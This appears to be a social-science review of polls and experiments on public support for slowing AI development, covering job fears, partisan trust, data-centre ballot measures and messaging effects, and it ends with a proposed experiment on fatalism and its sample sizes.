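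In YouGov's February 2026 poll, 63% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs and 7% thought it would increase it. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) notes that people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely than others to want to restrict it. These people expect a large change and want to limit it, whereas people resigned to it would mind it less. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders he could "just see" driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and said his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

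Support that rests on fears about jobs could weaken if the jobs survive. It could also shift to other policies. Borwein and colleagues point out that populist parties responded to earlier automation by blaming trade and immigration, and suggest that Republicans might do the same again.

Partisan views of AI have already shifted. In the 2023 study, Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By September 2026 Democrats were the more critical party, and the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly was 22 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Borwein and colleagues had expected such a shift because the Trump administration has allied itself with the large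 AI companies.

The gap between the parties depends on the question. On Annenberg's question, which prompts people to judge what a Republican-led government has done, the gap was also 22 points. On Rutgers' choice between strict and minimal regulation, which does not mention the administration, the gap was five points, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans for strict rules. AP-NORC's question about pace did not mention the administration either, so loyalty to the president cannot fully explain the gap. Still, a majority of Republicans favored caution in every one of these polls. The loyalties have changed while the overall majority has held, which suggests that the majority does not depend on either party's leaders.

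### Preferences outside the United States

Pollsters in other countries seldom ask whether AI should slow down, but a few studies cover similar questions. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

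People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. Because the features varied from one proposal to the next, some pairs would have had the same aim, leaving no choice between safety and innovation. When the aims differed, people probably chose safety about 60% of the time. This is less than the 70% or more in the American polls, perhaps because respondents had other features to weigh, and perhaps because the sample includes countries that are keener on AI.

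The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was very slight, and chance would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100, too often to count as reliable. Yet China was among the countries where people agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation. Chinese respondents apparently did not see regulation as a way to put safety ahead of innovation, which is another reason not to treat support for regulation as support for slowing AI. A preference for safety is also not quite the same as a wish for slower development, since a government could try to make police software safer without delaying the next AI model.

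Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. The researchers therefore expect opinion to change as people see what AI does, much as dramatic events have changed views on regulating nuclear power. Well-educated respondents with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety. Many legislators and officials belong to this group, so the people who decide on a slowdown may favor it less than the public does.

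People in other countries may be more positive about AI than Americans are. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a World Values Survey question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It sorted respondents into eleven groups by their wider values, and the share with a favourable view ranged from 49% to 62%. Optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of a favourable answer. Among Annenberg's American respondents, 18% expected AI to have a positive effect on their country over the next ten years and 39% expected a negative one. The questions differ, and people who think AI is good for humanity may still want it slowed. But the majority for slower development, though secure in the United States, could be much smaller in a country where most people expect to benefit from AI.

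Any international agreement to slow AI would depend above all on the United States and China, where the public was less interested in international rules than people in five other countries were. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

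## Whether people think they can influence AI, and whether they act

Most Americans want AI slowed, but legislators will feel little pressure unless some of those people write letters, join campaigns or change their votes over the issue. People who think nobody can influence AI have little reason to do any of this. Pollsters have asked how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives and how far they trust the government to regulate it, but have rarely asked directly whether governments could slow AI if they chose to.

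### Control over AI in daily life

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel in June 2025. They asked how much control people had over the use of AI in their lives. Fifty-seven percent said not too much or none, 30% said some, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. In a separate question, 61% said they wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024. The share who were unsure fell from 26% to 21%, which matches most of that rise.

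The 57% figure measures personal control over AI, which is different from political efficacy, internal or external, so it isn't a measure of fatalism. A nurse may have no way to refuse the software her hospital buys and still think Congress could order a company to stop training a model. A retired man who uses no AI may feel in full control of his own life and be certain that nobody can prevent superhuman AI. Neither person's answer would show what they think of a pause.

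The demand for more control is more useful evidence. If people had come to accept AI, most should be comfortable with the control they have, but only 17% were. However, much of this discomfort may be about work or privacy. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), when a pollster asked voters whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption.

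Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* reports a similar pattern in medicine. In a June 2026 survey, 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

### Confidence in the government and the parties

Questions about government come closer to measuring external efficacy. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The question does not distinguish fatalists from people who think officials will not try to regulate AI or will do it badly.

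The results by party suggest that much of the doubt is about who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 74% in 2026, when Donald Trump was. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. People who believe that nobody can control AI should believe it under either president, so the net change of 20 points among Democrats suggests that many of them doubt this government in particular.

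Neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with it. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked about 12 policy areas in July. On AI, 51% of adults agreed with neither party, the highest share for any of the 12, followed by 33% on the budget deficit.

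People who trust neither party can still believe that a better government could control AI, and the British public seems to think this way. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) surveyed 2,911 UK adults. According to the study's website, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, 80% do not trust the government to manage AI and 85% want stronger government action, so at least 65% must hold both opinions. People who want stronger action probably think government can affect AI, although some may demand it as a protest.

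Distrust of both parties still affects how people act. Voters who would choose a candidate because of AI need to see a difference between the candidates, and about half the public sees no party it agrees with on the issue.

### How AI ranks among other issues

Pollsters can find out which issues are already on people's minds by asking them to name the most important one without offering a list. Pew Research Center (2026) did this in July, asking 1,793 adults which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates talk about. Two percent named technology or AI, 27% named an economic issue, and another 27% gave no answer.

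Other pollsters gave respondents a list and got much the same result. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) covered likely voters in competitive House districts, and Puck (2026) published a national survey of voters. Two October polls asked about data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI. NBC News conducted one, which Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses. TrueDot.ai conducted the other with funding from OpenAI, and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) analyses it.

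| Poll in 2026 | Question | Share naming AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | Top priority for Congress | 1% (AI) |
| Pew Research Center, July | Issue candidates should talk about | 2% (technology or AI) |
| Puck, July | Most important issue facing the country | 2% (AI) |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% (AI data centres) |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Most important issue in own vote | 3% (data centres) |

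AI's total rose to only 4% when Puck's survey also asked for a second choice, which can capture concerns that a single answer leaves out. The cost of living was the first or second choice of 45% of respondents.

Some pollsters think AI matters more to voters than this. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because few people chose those issues in Puck's survey. When first and second choices were combined, gun rights and abortion each got 2%, below AI, and the environment and climate change got 6%, just above it. All of these issues were far below prices.

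Prompted questions produce much larger numbers. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important for candidates in the 2028 presidential election to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Hardly anyone will tell a pollster that a plan is unimportant, so this is better evidence that voters would welcome one than that they would choose a candidate because of it.

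Congressional staff seem to share the low estimate. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in the spring which issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% put AI or data centres in the top three, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Staffers who think voters rank AI this low have little reason to warn their bosses about it.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

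Data centres still featured heavily in the campaign. The Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Jon Husted, his Republican opponent for a Senate seat, the face of data centres in Ohio, and won by about five points. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had generally supported data centres but issued an executive order restricting them after his Republican opponent attacked him as too friendly to technology companies, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that Francesca Hong campaigned for the Democratic nomination for governor of Wisconsin on a full moratorium.

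It is hard to say how many votes this moved, because the poll results depend so much on the question asked. Lundry reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centres crucial. But only 3% of TrueDot.ai's respondents named data centres as their most important issue, placing them 14th out of 15.

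TrueDot.ai also split its 1,952 registered voters at random and asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. Fifty-seven percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to those who said yes. Counting everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. OpenAI needs data centres and would probably prefer the lower number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Lundry concludes that many people will say an issue influenced them unless the pollster first lets them say it did not. The exit polls skipped that step, so their figures are probably too high.

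Other issues also rated higher on the same scale. In the NBC exit poll, about 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

Other considerations often mattered more than data centres to voters who disliked them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most opponents of a local data centre voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one in their community, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

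Some Democrats saw an opportunity in AI data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground contests. AP-NORC's question about AI in general had given them a lead of only two points, within the margin of error. Climate Power's result should be treated with caution because the group wanted Democrats to campaign on the issue, but both results could be right if voters connect data centres with a president who defends them. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, leaving little to argue about. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to try the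 message.

### Local votes on data centres

Residents have acted when they could block a local project themselves. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning by about 80%.

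Lundry tracked 47 local measures about data centres that were voted on in ten states on 3 November. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them and took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. Earlier in the year, Monterey Park in California approved the country's first permanent ban on data centres with more than 86% of the vote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also counted bills to pause construction in more than ten states. By the summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres, and protesters were rallying against construction in dozens of states.

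These places may have been unusually hostile, since residents who do not mind a data centre rarely organise a vote about one. National polls also lean towards opposition, but with a smaller majority. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* to 61% in its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Between the two surveys, strong opposition rose from 31% to 44% and support fell from 21% to 14%.

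Local opposition has probably stopped some data centre projects. Healthy Climate Wisconsin, a nonprofit that raises awareness of data centres' health risks, says local resistance preceded four cancellations and one pause in the state. Its director also says Wisconsin policymakers hear more from residents about data centres than about any other issue. The Executive Brief's *40 of 69 competitive House districts have data centers* reports both claims, but the nonprofit is a weak source for them because it has a stake in the fight. Developers also cancel projects because they cannot get electricity, customers or loans, so a cancellation that follows a protest may have another cause. The ballot results are much firmer evidence because officials counted the votes.

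Stopping a data centre also slows AI less than it may seem, because the company can often build in another town. A pause by a large state is harder to avoid, and Brookings expects that more moratoriums would slow AI's growth.

### Whether data-centre opponents object to AI

Brookings argues that opposing data centres has become a way for people to express their worries about AI. Residents have little control over how technology companies release AI, but data centres need local permits. If Brookings is right, the votes show that people who seem resigned to AI will act against it when they get the chance.

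The Annenberg survey counts against a strong version of this argument. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet 64% of non-users and 60% of the heaviest users opposed data centres, a gap that should have been much larger if dislike of AI were the main reason for opposition. Opposition also rose by 12 points between the two surveys, while expectations about AI barely changed. A more direct test would compare opposition among people who expect good effects from AI with opposition among those who expect bad ones, regardless of how much they use it.

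Opposition to data centres also depends heavily on where they are. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. An objection to AI should apply wherever the data centre is, so it could explain part of the 40% national opposition but cannot explain the 25-point difference between the country and the town.

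Higher electricity bills were voters' top concern about data centres in a TrueDot.ai poll, at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. McDowell News' *Data center politics* describes a Gallup poll in which half of respondents mentioned the effect on resources, the leading reason for opposition. According to Brookings, Reuters and Ipsos found that 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates.

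Younger adults are a partial exception. In the Annenberg survey, 70% of those under 30 opposed local data centres, against 57% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people are less likely to own a home that could lose value, so worry about AI may explain more of their opposition. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

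Most opponents therefore seem to be motivated mainly by power bills, water and land, and a minority by AI itself. Lundry adds that some voters feel politicians don't listen, a grievance that fits neither group. In the TrueDot.ai poll, 28% said this had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities. Wilmington voters were overruling their own council on a project that had already collapsed, so some probably cared about who gets to decide.

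### Why so few people act on AI itself

People may not act because they think action is useless, or because other issues matter more to them. A voter deciding whether to spend an evening lobbying may think the campaign is unlikely to succeed, or she may care too little about the outcome to give up the evening.

The ranking polls favour the second explanation for most people. In Puck's survey, only 2% named AI as the most important issue facing the country. Someone who dreads AI and believes nobody can stop it could still have given that answer. Questions about voting are harder to interpret, because a person who is very worried about AI may leave it out of her decision if she trusts neither party to deal with it. This could partly explain TrueDot.ai's 3%, but it should not affect Puck's 2%.

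The two percent of American adults who care about AI more than any other issue number more than five million. If most of them are inactive, it cannot be because they consider AI a low priority, so despair is a more likely explanation for them than for everyone else.

The data-centre votes do not settle whether hope of success leads people to act, because they changed several things at once. People have a better chance of success with a local measure. About 260,000 people voted on 47 measures, an average of roughly 5,500 each, and a zoning proposal in Sprigg Township, Ohio, passed with 53% of 627 ballots, a margin of fewer than 50 votes. But voters who expect a higher power bill also have a more personal stake, and voting on a measure takes little effort for someone already at the polling station. Wilmington's petition is better evidence that hope matters, since gathering signatures takes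 effort and residents did it when they had a way to win, though they also had a clear local reason to care.

Pollsters could measure whether a sense of futility keeps people from acting by comparing how often equally worried people act when they do and don't think governments could slow AI. To measure whether people act less on AI because other issues matter more to them, pollsters would also need to ask which issue each person ranks first, and what that person has done about that issue and about AI in the past year. The questions should name specific acts, such as writing to a representative, signing a petition or going to a protest, because people tend to exaggerate their general interest in politics.

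If people don't act on AI because it is a low priority for them, those who rank it first should act on it about as often as people who rank immigration first act on immigration. If people don't act because they think it would be futile, those who rank AI first should act less often than that, and the gap should be largest among those who think Congress could not slow AI. This comparison would not settle the cause, because taking part in a campaign can make people feel more effective. Interviewing the same people before and after an opportunity to act would help. The best opportunity would be a state referendum on licensing the most powerful AI models, because the vote could affect the pace of AI without affecting the view from anyone's home, their water supply or their electricity bill.

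## What experiments on messages about AI show

Unlike polls, experiments that randomly assign what people read can show whether a message about AI makes them give up on slowing it. Researchers have run at least a dozen, almost always to vary how good or bad AI's effects sound, and have paid much less attention to whether anyone can stop AI.

### Bad news about jobs

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) comes closest to showing that people give up. The researchers first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, which showed that the public tends to think AI replaces more jobs than it creates. People who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for their politics and background.

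To find out whether the belief causes the disengagement, the researchers ran two nationally representative experiments, one with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and a replication with 1,200 in the United States. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read a scenario in which AI replaces human labour, and others read one in which it creates new jobs. In both countries, people who read that AI replaces labour reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development. With about 600 people per group, each experiment could detect a difference as small as roughly 0.16 standard deviations.

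The fall in willingness to engage is consistent with people giving up, but the researchers varied whether AI's effects were bad, not whether they were unavoidable. People who hear that a river will probably flood their street may fill sandbags, though they have much less reason to if they hear that the water will come over any wall they build. Similarly, someone who reads that AI will replace workers may decide that the government should slow it down. In the survey by Borwein and colleagues, people who expected AI to replace workers were the most supportive of taxing and regulating it.

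Some participants may have inferred that job losses were unavoidable. But if both scenarios sounded equally certain, the two groups should have been about equally likely to think that nobody could change AI's course, so something else must explain the difference between them. For example, people may have blamed the political system for letting AI take jobs and wanted less to do with politics. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the researchers did not study the psychological mechanism. Measures of trust in democracy and willingness to engage also do not show whether people still wanted AI slowed, so the experiments cannot distinguish people who gave up on slowing AI from people who stopped objecting to it.

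Both groups read about AI's effect on jobs, so the gap between them could also mean that good news about jobs made people more willing to engage. A much larger experiment included a group that read nothing. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They gave most participants one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, automation and AI raise productivity and create jobs. In the pessimistic speech, they destroy jobs and lower wages while technology tycoons collect the benefits. The balanced speech combined the two.

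Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. The table shows the answers of people who read no speech and the percentage-point change among those who read each speech.

| Speech | Politicians should intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign the pessimistic petition |
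|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% | 17% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (could be chance) | +0.9 (could be chance) |

The pessimistic speech increased demand for government action and did not make people noticeably less willing to sign a petition. Willingness to sign rose by an estimated 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a fall of more than about two points is unlikely. People who read the pessimistic speech were also nearly four points more willing to sign than those who read the optimistic one. By contrast, Granulo and colleagues found that bad news about jobs left people less willing to engage than good news did.

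One possible reason for the disagreement is that the pessimistic politician, after forecasting job losses, promised to protect workers and bring about a fair transition. If the scenarios of Granulo and colleagues contained no such promise, their readers had less reason to hope. But the balanced speech also promised to protect workers, and it lowered willingness to sign, mostly by putting people off the optimistic petition. The kind of action may also matter, since signing a petition means agreeing with a specific text, whereas engaging with AI's future is vague and sounds like more work.

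The speeches hardly addressed inevitability, and none included the claim that governments were powerless. The optimistic politician promised that "the march of technology is not stopped because of misplaced fears", which implies that someone could stop it. The pessimistic politician promised only that the march would not trample on people's livelihoods, which comes closer to treating the technology as inevitable and its consequences as open to change.

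Workers may also react more strongly when they see AI do their own job. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of language models doing the task each worker did most often. The videos changed support for restrictive policies such as taxing automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked as the most compelling, followed by messages about children.

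This method ranks the 18 messages against each other. It had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether even the top-ranked message makes people more likely to act. A message can be both compelling and discouraging, which would reconcile this ranking with the results of Granulo and colleagues. That explanation is consistent with the campaigners' own focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

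The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue for mobilising the public to win AI regulation. This is a bigger problem for their conclusion that such messages would lead to regulation than for their ranking of jobs above other themes, which suits no obvious agenda.

### When AI will arrive

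In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 US adults in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group saw no date.

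Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation, which is the policy most like slowing AI. The dates left these views essentially unchanged.

UC Merced's account of the effect on worry is inconsistent. The university reports that nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the group given 2060 worried significantly more than people given no date. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable. The safer conclusion is that reading any date raised worry a little.

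These texts resemble talk of inevitability more than the job scenarios do, because they concern whether and when AI will come. The dated texts neither weakened nor strengthened support for limiting automation. Support should have fallen if hearing that AI is on its way made people give in, and risen if it made them defiant. With about 600 people in each group, though, the experiment would probably have missed any change smaller than about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

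The texts also did not mention whether anyone could prevent the technology, and many readers may not have believed the dates. An experiment cannot show the effects of a belief if its text fails to change that belief. By March 2024, Americans had heard predictions about AI for more than a year since the release of ChatGPT, so another forecast may have given them little new information.

### Stories of catastrophe

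Warnings about human extinction might also make people feel helpless, especially when they describe AI that escapes human control. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the earliest of these experiments, a survey of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Some respondents read a single sentence warning that AI brings dangers and could end humanity, some read that it could solve many of the world's problems, some read both and some read neither. The researchers combined answers to three questions, about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, into a scale from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favour).

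People who read the warning scored 2.41 and those who read no sentence scored 2.50, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in scores between the warning and the hopeful sentence was reliable but small, at 0.17 standard deviations. Pictures affected support only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning with images of menacing film AIs such as Skynet, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Siri and Alexa. Even in the lowest-scoring group, the average answer was slightly in favour of AI.

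Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw either no headlines or five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed in content but not style.

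Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February, they increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In May, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in June.

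This is mild evidence against Tristan Harris's claim that people who hear about many AI risks feel overwhelmed and shut down. If reading about extinction had this effect, people's concern about other harms should have fallen. But people can stay worried and still lose the will to act. The researchers also asked whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it. Those answers would be a better test, but the article's main results cover only how people rated risks and benefits. Participants also came from Prolific, whose users see less risk in AI than other Americans do.

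Existential risk came last of the six themes that Trippenbach and colleagues tested. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of comparable personal experience. A warning about extinction can be less compelling than a message about jobs and still move some people to act, so the test cannot show that such warnings discourage people. The low ranking may simply mean that people think extinction is unlikely, since participants in the June experiment by Hoes and Gilardi rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms.

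None of these warnings implies that advanced AI is inevitable. People might be unable to control a machine once it is built but still be able to stop a company from building it. If anything, the prospect of losing control later is a reason to stop a company now. Readers who miss this distinction may become more fatalistic, but the researchers did not ask them whether governments could prevent such a machine from being built.

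### How far beliefs carry over to policy

Messages usually change what people believe about AI much more than what they want done about it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to five groups. Two groups read that AI helps save energy, two read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries, and one read nothing. Within each pair, one group's text was attributed to a scientist and the other's to a journalist, which made little difference.

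Respondents rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The positive texts raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the negative texts lowered it by 29.4. The negative texts also raised average support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a similar scale. This change in policy views was less than a fifth as large as the change in belief.

The positive texts lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which the paper's abstract presents as a finding. But a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, even on the researchers' one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach by counting only changes in the predicted direction. Only the journalist's version had a statistically significant effect, lowering support by 6 points. The evidence is clearer that bad news raised support for regulation, just as the pessimistic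 speech raised demand for intervention.

These texts didn't address whether AI could be stopped, but their effects give some idea of what to expect from a message that does. If belief in inevitability affects policy support the way belief about energy use does, a text that greatly strengthened that belief would change support for slowing AI by only a few points. The comparison is rough, because someone who thinks regulation is useless has a different reason to reject it than someone who thinks it is unnecessary.

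Such changes may also fade quickly. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again between December 2024 and January 2025 and found no remaining differences in policy views between people who had read different speeches. They note that a single short text tends to have brief effects, and that Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government came between the two surveys. Brief effects could still matter if people hear the same message every week.

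### Messages that people can control AI

Granulo suggests in LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) that communicators tell people democratic choices can shape AI's future. This message is the opposite of a claim that AI is inevitable, but he and his colleagues did not test it.

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, tested some similar texts in three experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023 (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). The experiments covered 32 short texts, each shown for at least 30 seconds. In one text, people work together to create a future in which collective decisions determine how companies develop AI. In another, the wealthy have rigged the system, "but it doesn't have to be this way".

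The surveys included nearly all the questions needed to study fatalism. There were questions about whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI" (a measure of collective efficacy), whether the government could, and whether people supported regulation. The first survey also included a question about halting AI until an independent assessment was complete. But the graphs the institute published show only changes in people's understanding of AI. For example, a text describing the people who choose data, write programs and interpret results reduced belief that AI does not need humans by about 4%, and a version that also mentioned human bias reduced it by about 6%.

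FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, advises them to distinguish AI from human thinking, saying this "reduces fatalism and fear". The evidence comes mostly from conversations. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people in interviews and focus groups stopped talking about AI as an outside force taking over society and began to describe it as a technology that humans can control. The interviews had 100 participants and the focus groups had 36, with no comparison group for either. People may also have repeated what they had just read to please the interviewer.

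In the same conversations, telling people that AI is not conscious reassured those who had feared it would take over. Someone who no longer fears a takeover may feel more able to influence AI but see less need to slow it. A message can therefore reduce both fatalism and support for slowing AI, and a researcher who measured only support would wrongly conclude that fatalism makes people want to slow AI. To isolate the effect of believing AI is inevitable, a message has to change whether people think AI can be stopped without changing how dangerous they think it is.

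### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers tell some people that AI is unstoppable, tell others that governments can stop it, and then measure support for slowing AI or willingness to take part in politics. Researchers have run similar experiments with messages about climate change, and the existing AI experiments offer enough practical lessons to design the missing AI experiment.

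Three groups would read the same short description of expert-level AI, including its promised benefits and its risks. One group would read nothing else. The other two would also read that leading companies expect to build it within a few years, followed by one of two endings:

- Inevitable: companies in other countries would carry on whatever Congress did, so no government can prevent this technology.
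- Preventable: only a few companies can build this technology, and governments could stop them if they chose to.

Both endings use arguments that experts make. Because both groups read the same forecast, any difference between them would come from their beliefs about whether people can influence AI's development, not from their expectation that advanced AI will arrive. The distinction matters because the experiments on speed limits and phone bans suggest that people resist a restriction they might escape and accept one they consider certain.

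To check that the endings work, the researchers would run a pilot with a few hundred people. They should ask whether governments could prevent companies from building expert-level AI and how dangerous the technology is. The two groups should give clearly different answers to the first question and similar answers to the second. If readers of the preventable ending saw more danger, perhaps because talk of stopping something implies that it is harmful, the researchers would have to rewrite that ending.

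The main survey should ask how glad or sorry people would be if AI development slowed down, and whether they support a law to slow it. It should then give them a chance to act, such as by signing a petition for slower development. Battiston and colleagues found that about 43% of respondents were willing to sign a petition but only about 3% did. This gap may be partly because the polling company allowed a link to the petitions only at the end of the survey. Researchers could also give each person a $1 bonus and let them donate it to a group campaigning for slower AI.

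People who gave up would then sign and donate less often, but would be as glad as anyone else to see AI slow down. People who gave in would be less glad, and those who felt reactance would support the law more strongly.

The number of people required depends on the size of the change that researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

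*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares giving a certain answer in each group. The starting shares below come from Bryson Gillette's survey and from Battiston and colleagues.

| Outcome | Share without the message | Share with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports slow, heavily regulated development | 73% | 69% | about 2,000 |
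| Says they would sign a petition | 45% | 42% | about 4,300 |
| Signs a petition | 3% | 2% | about 3,800 |

Groups of 4,300 would be large enough to measure all three outcomes. The study would then need about 13,000 people in total, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed. With groups of 600, like those in the experiments on jobs and arrival dates, a study could reliably detect a fall in support only if it were about seven points or more.

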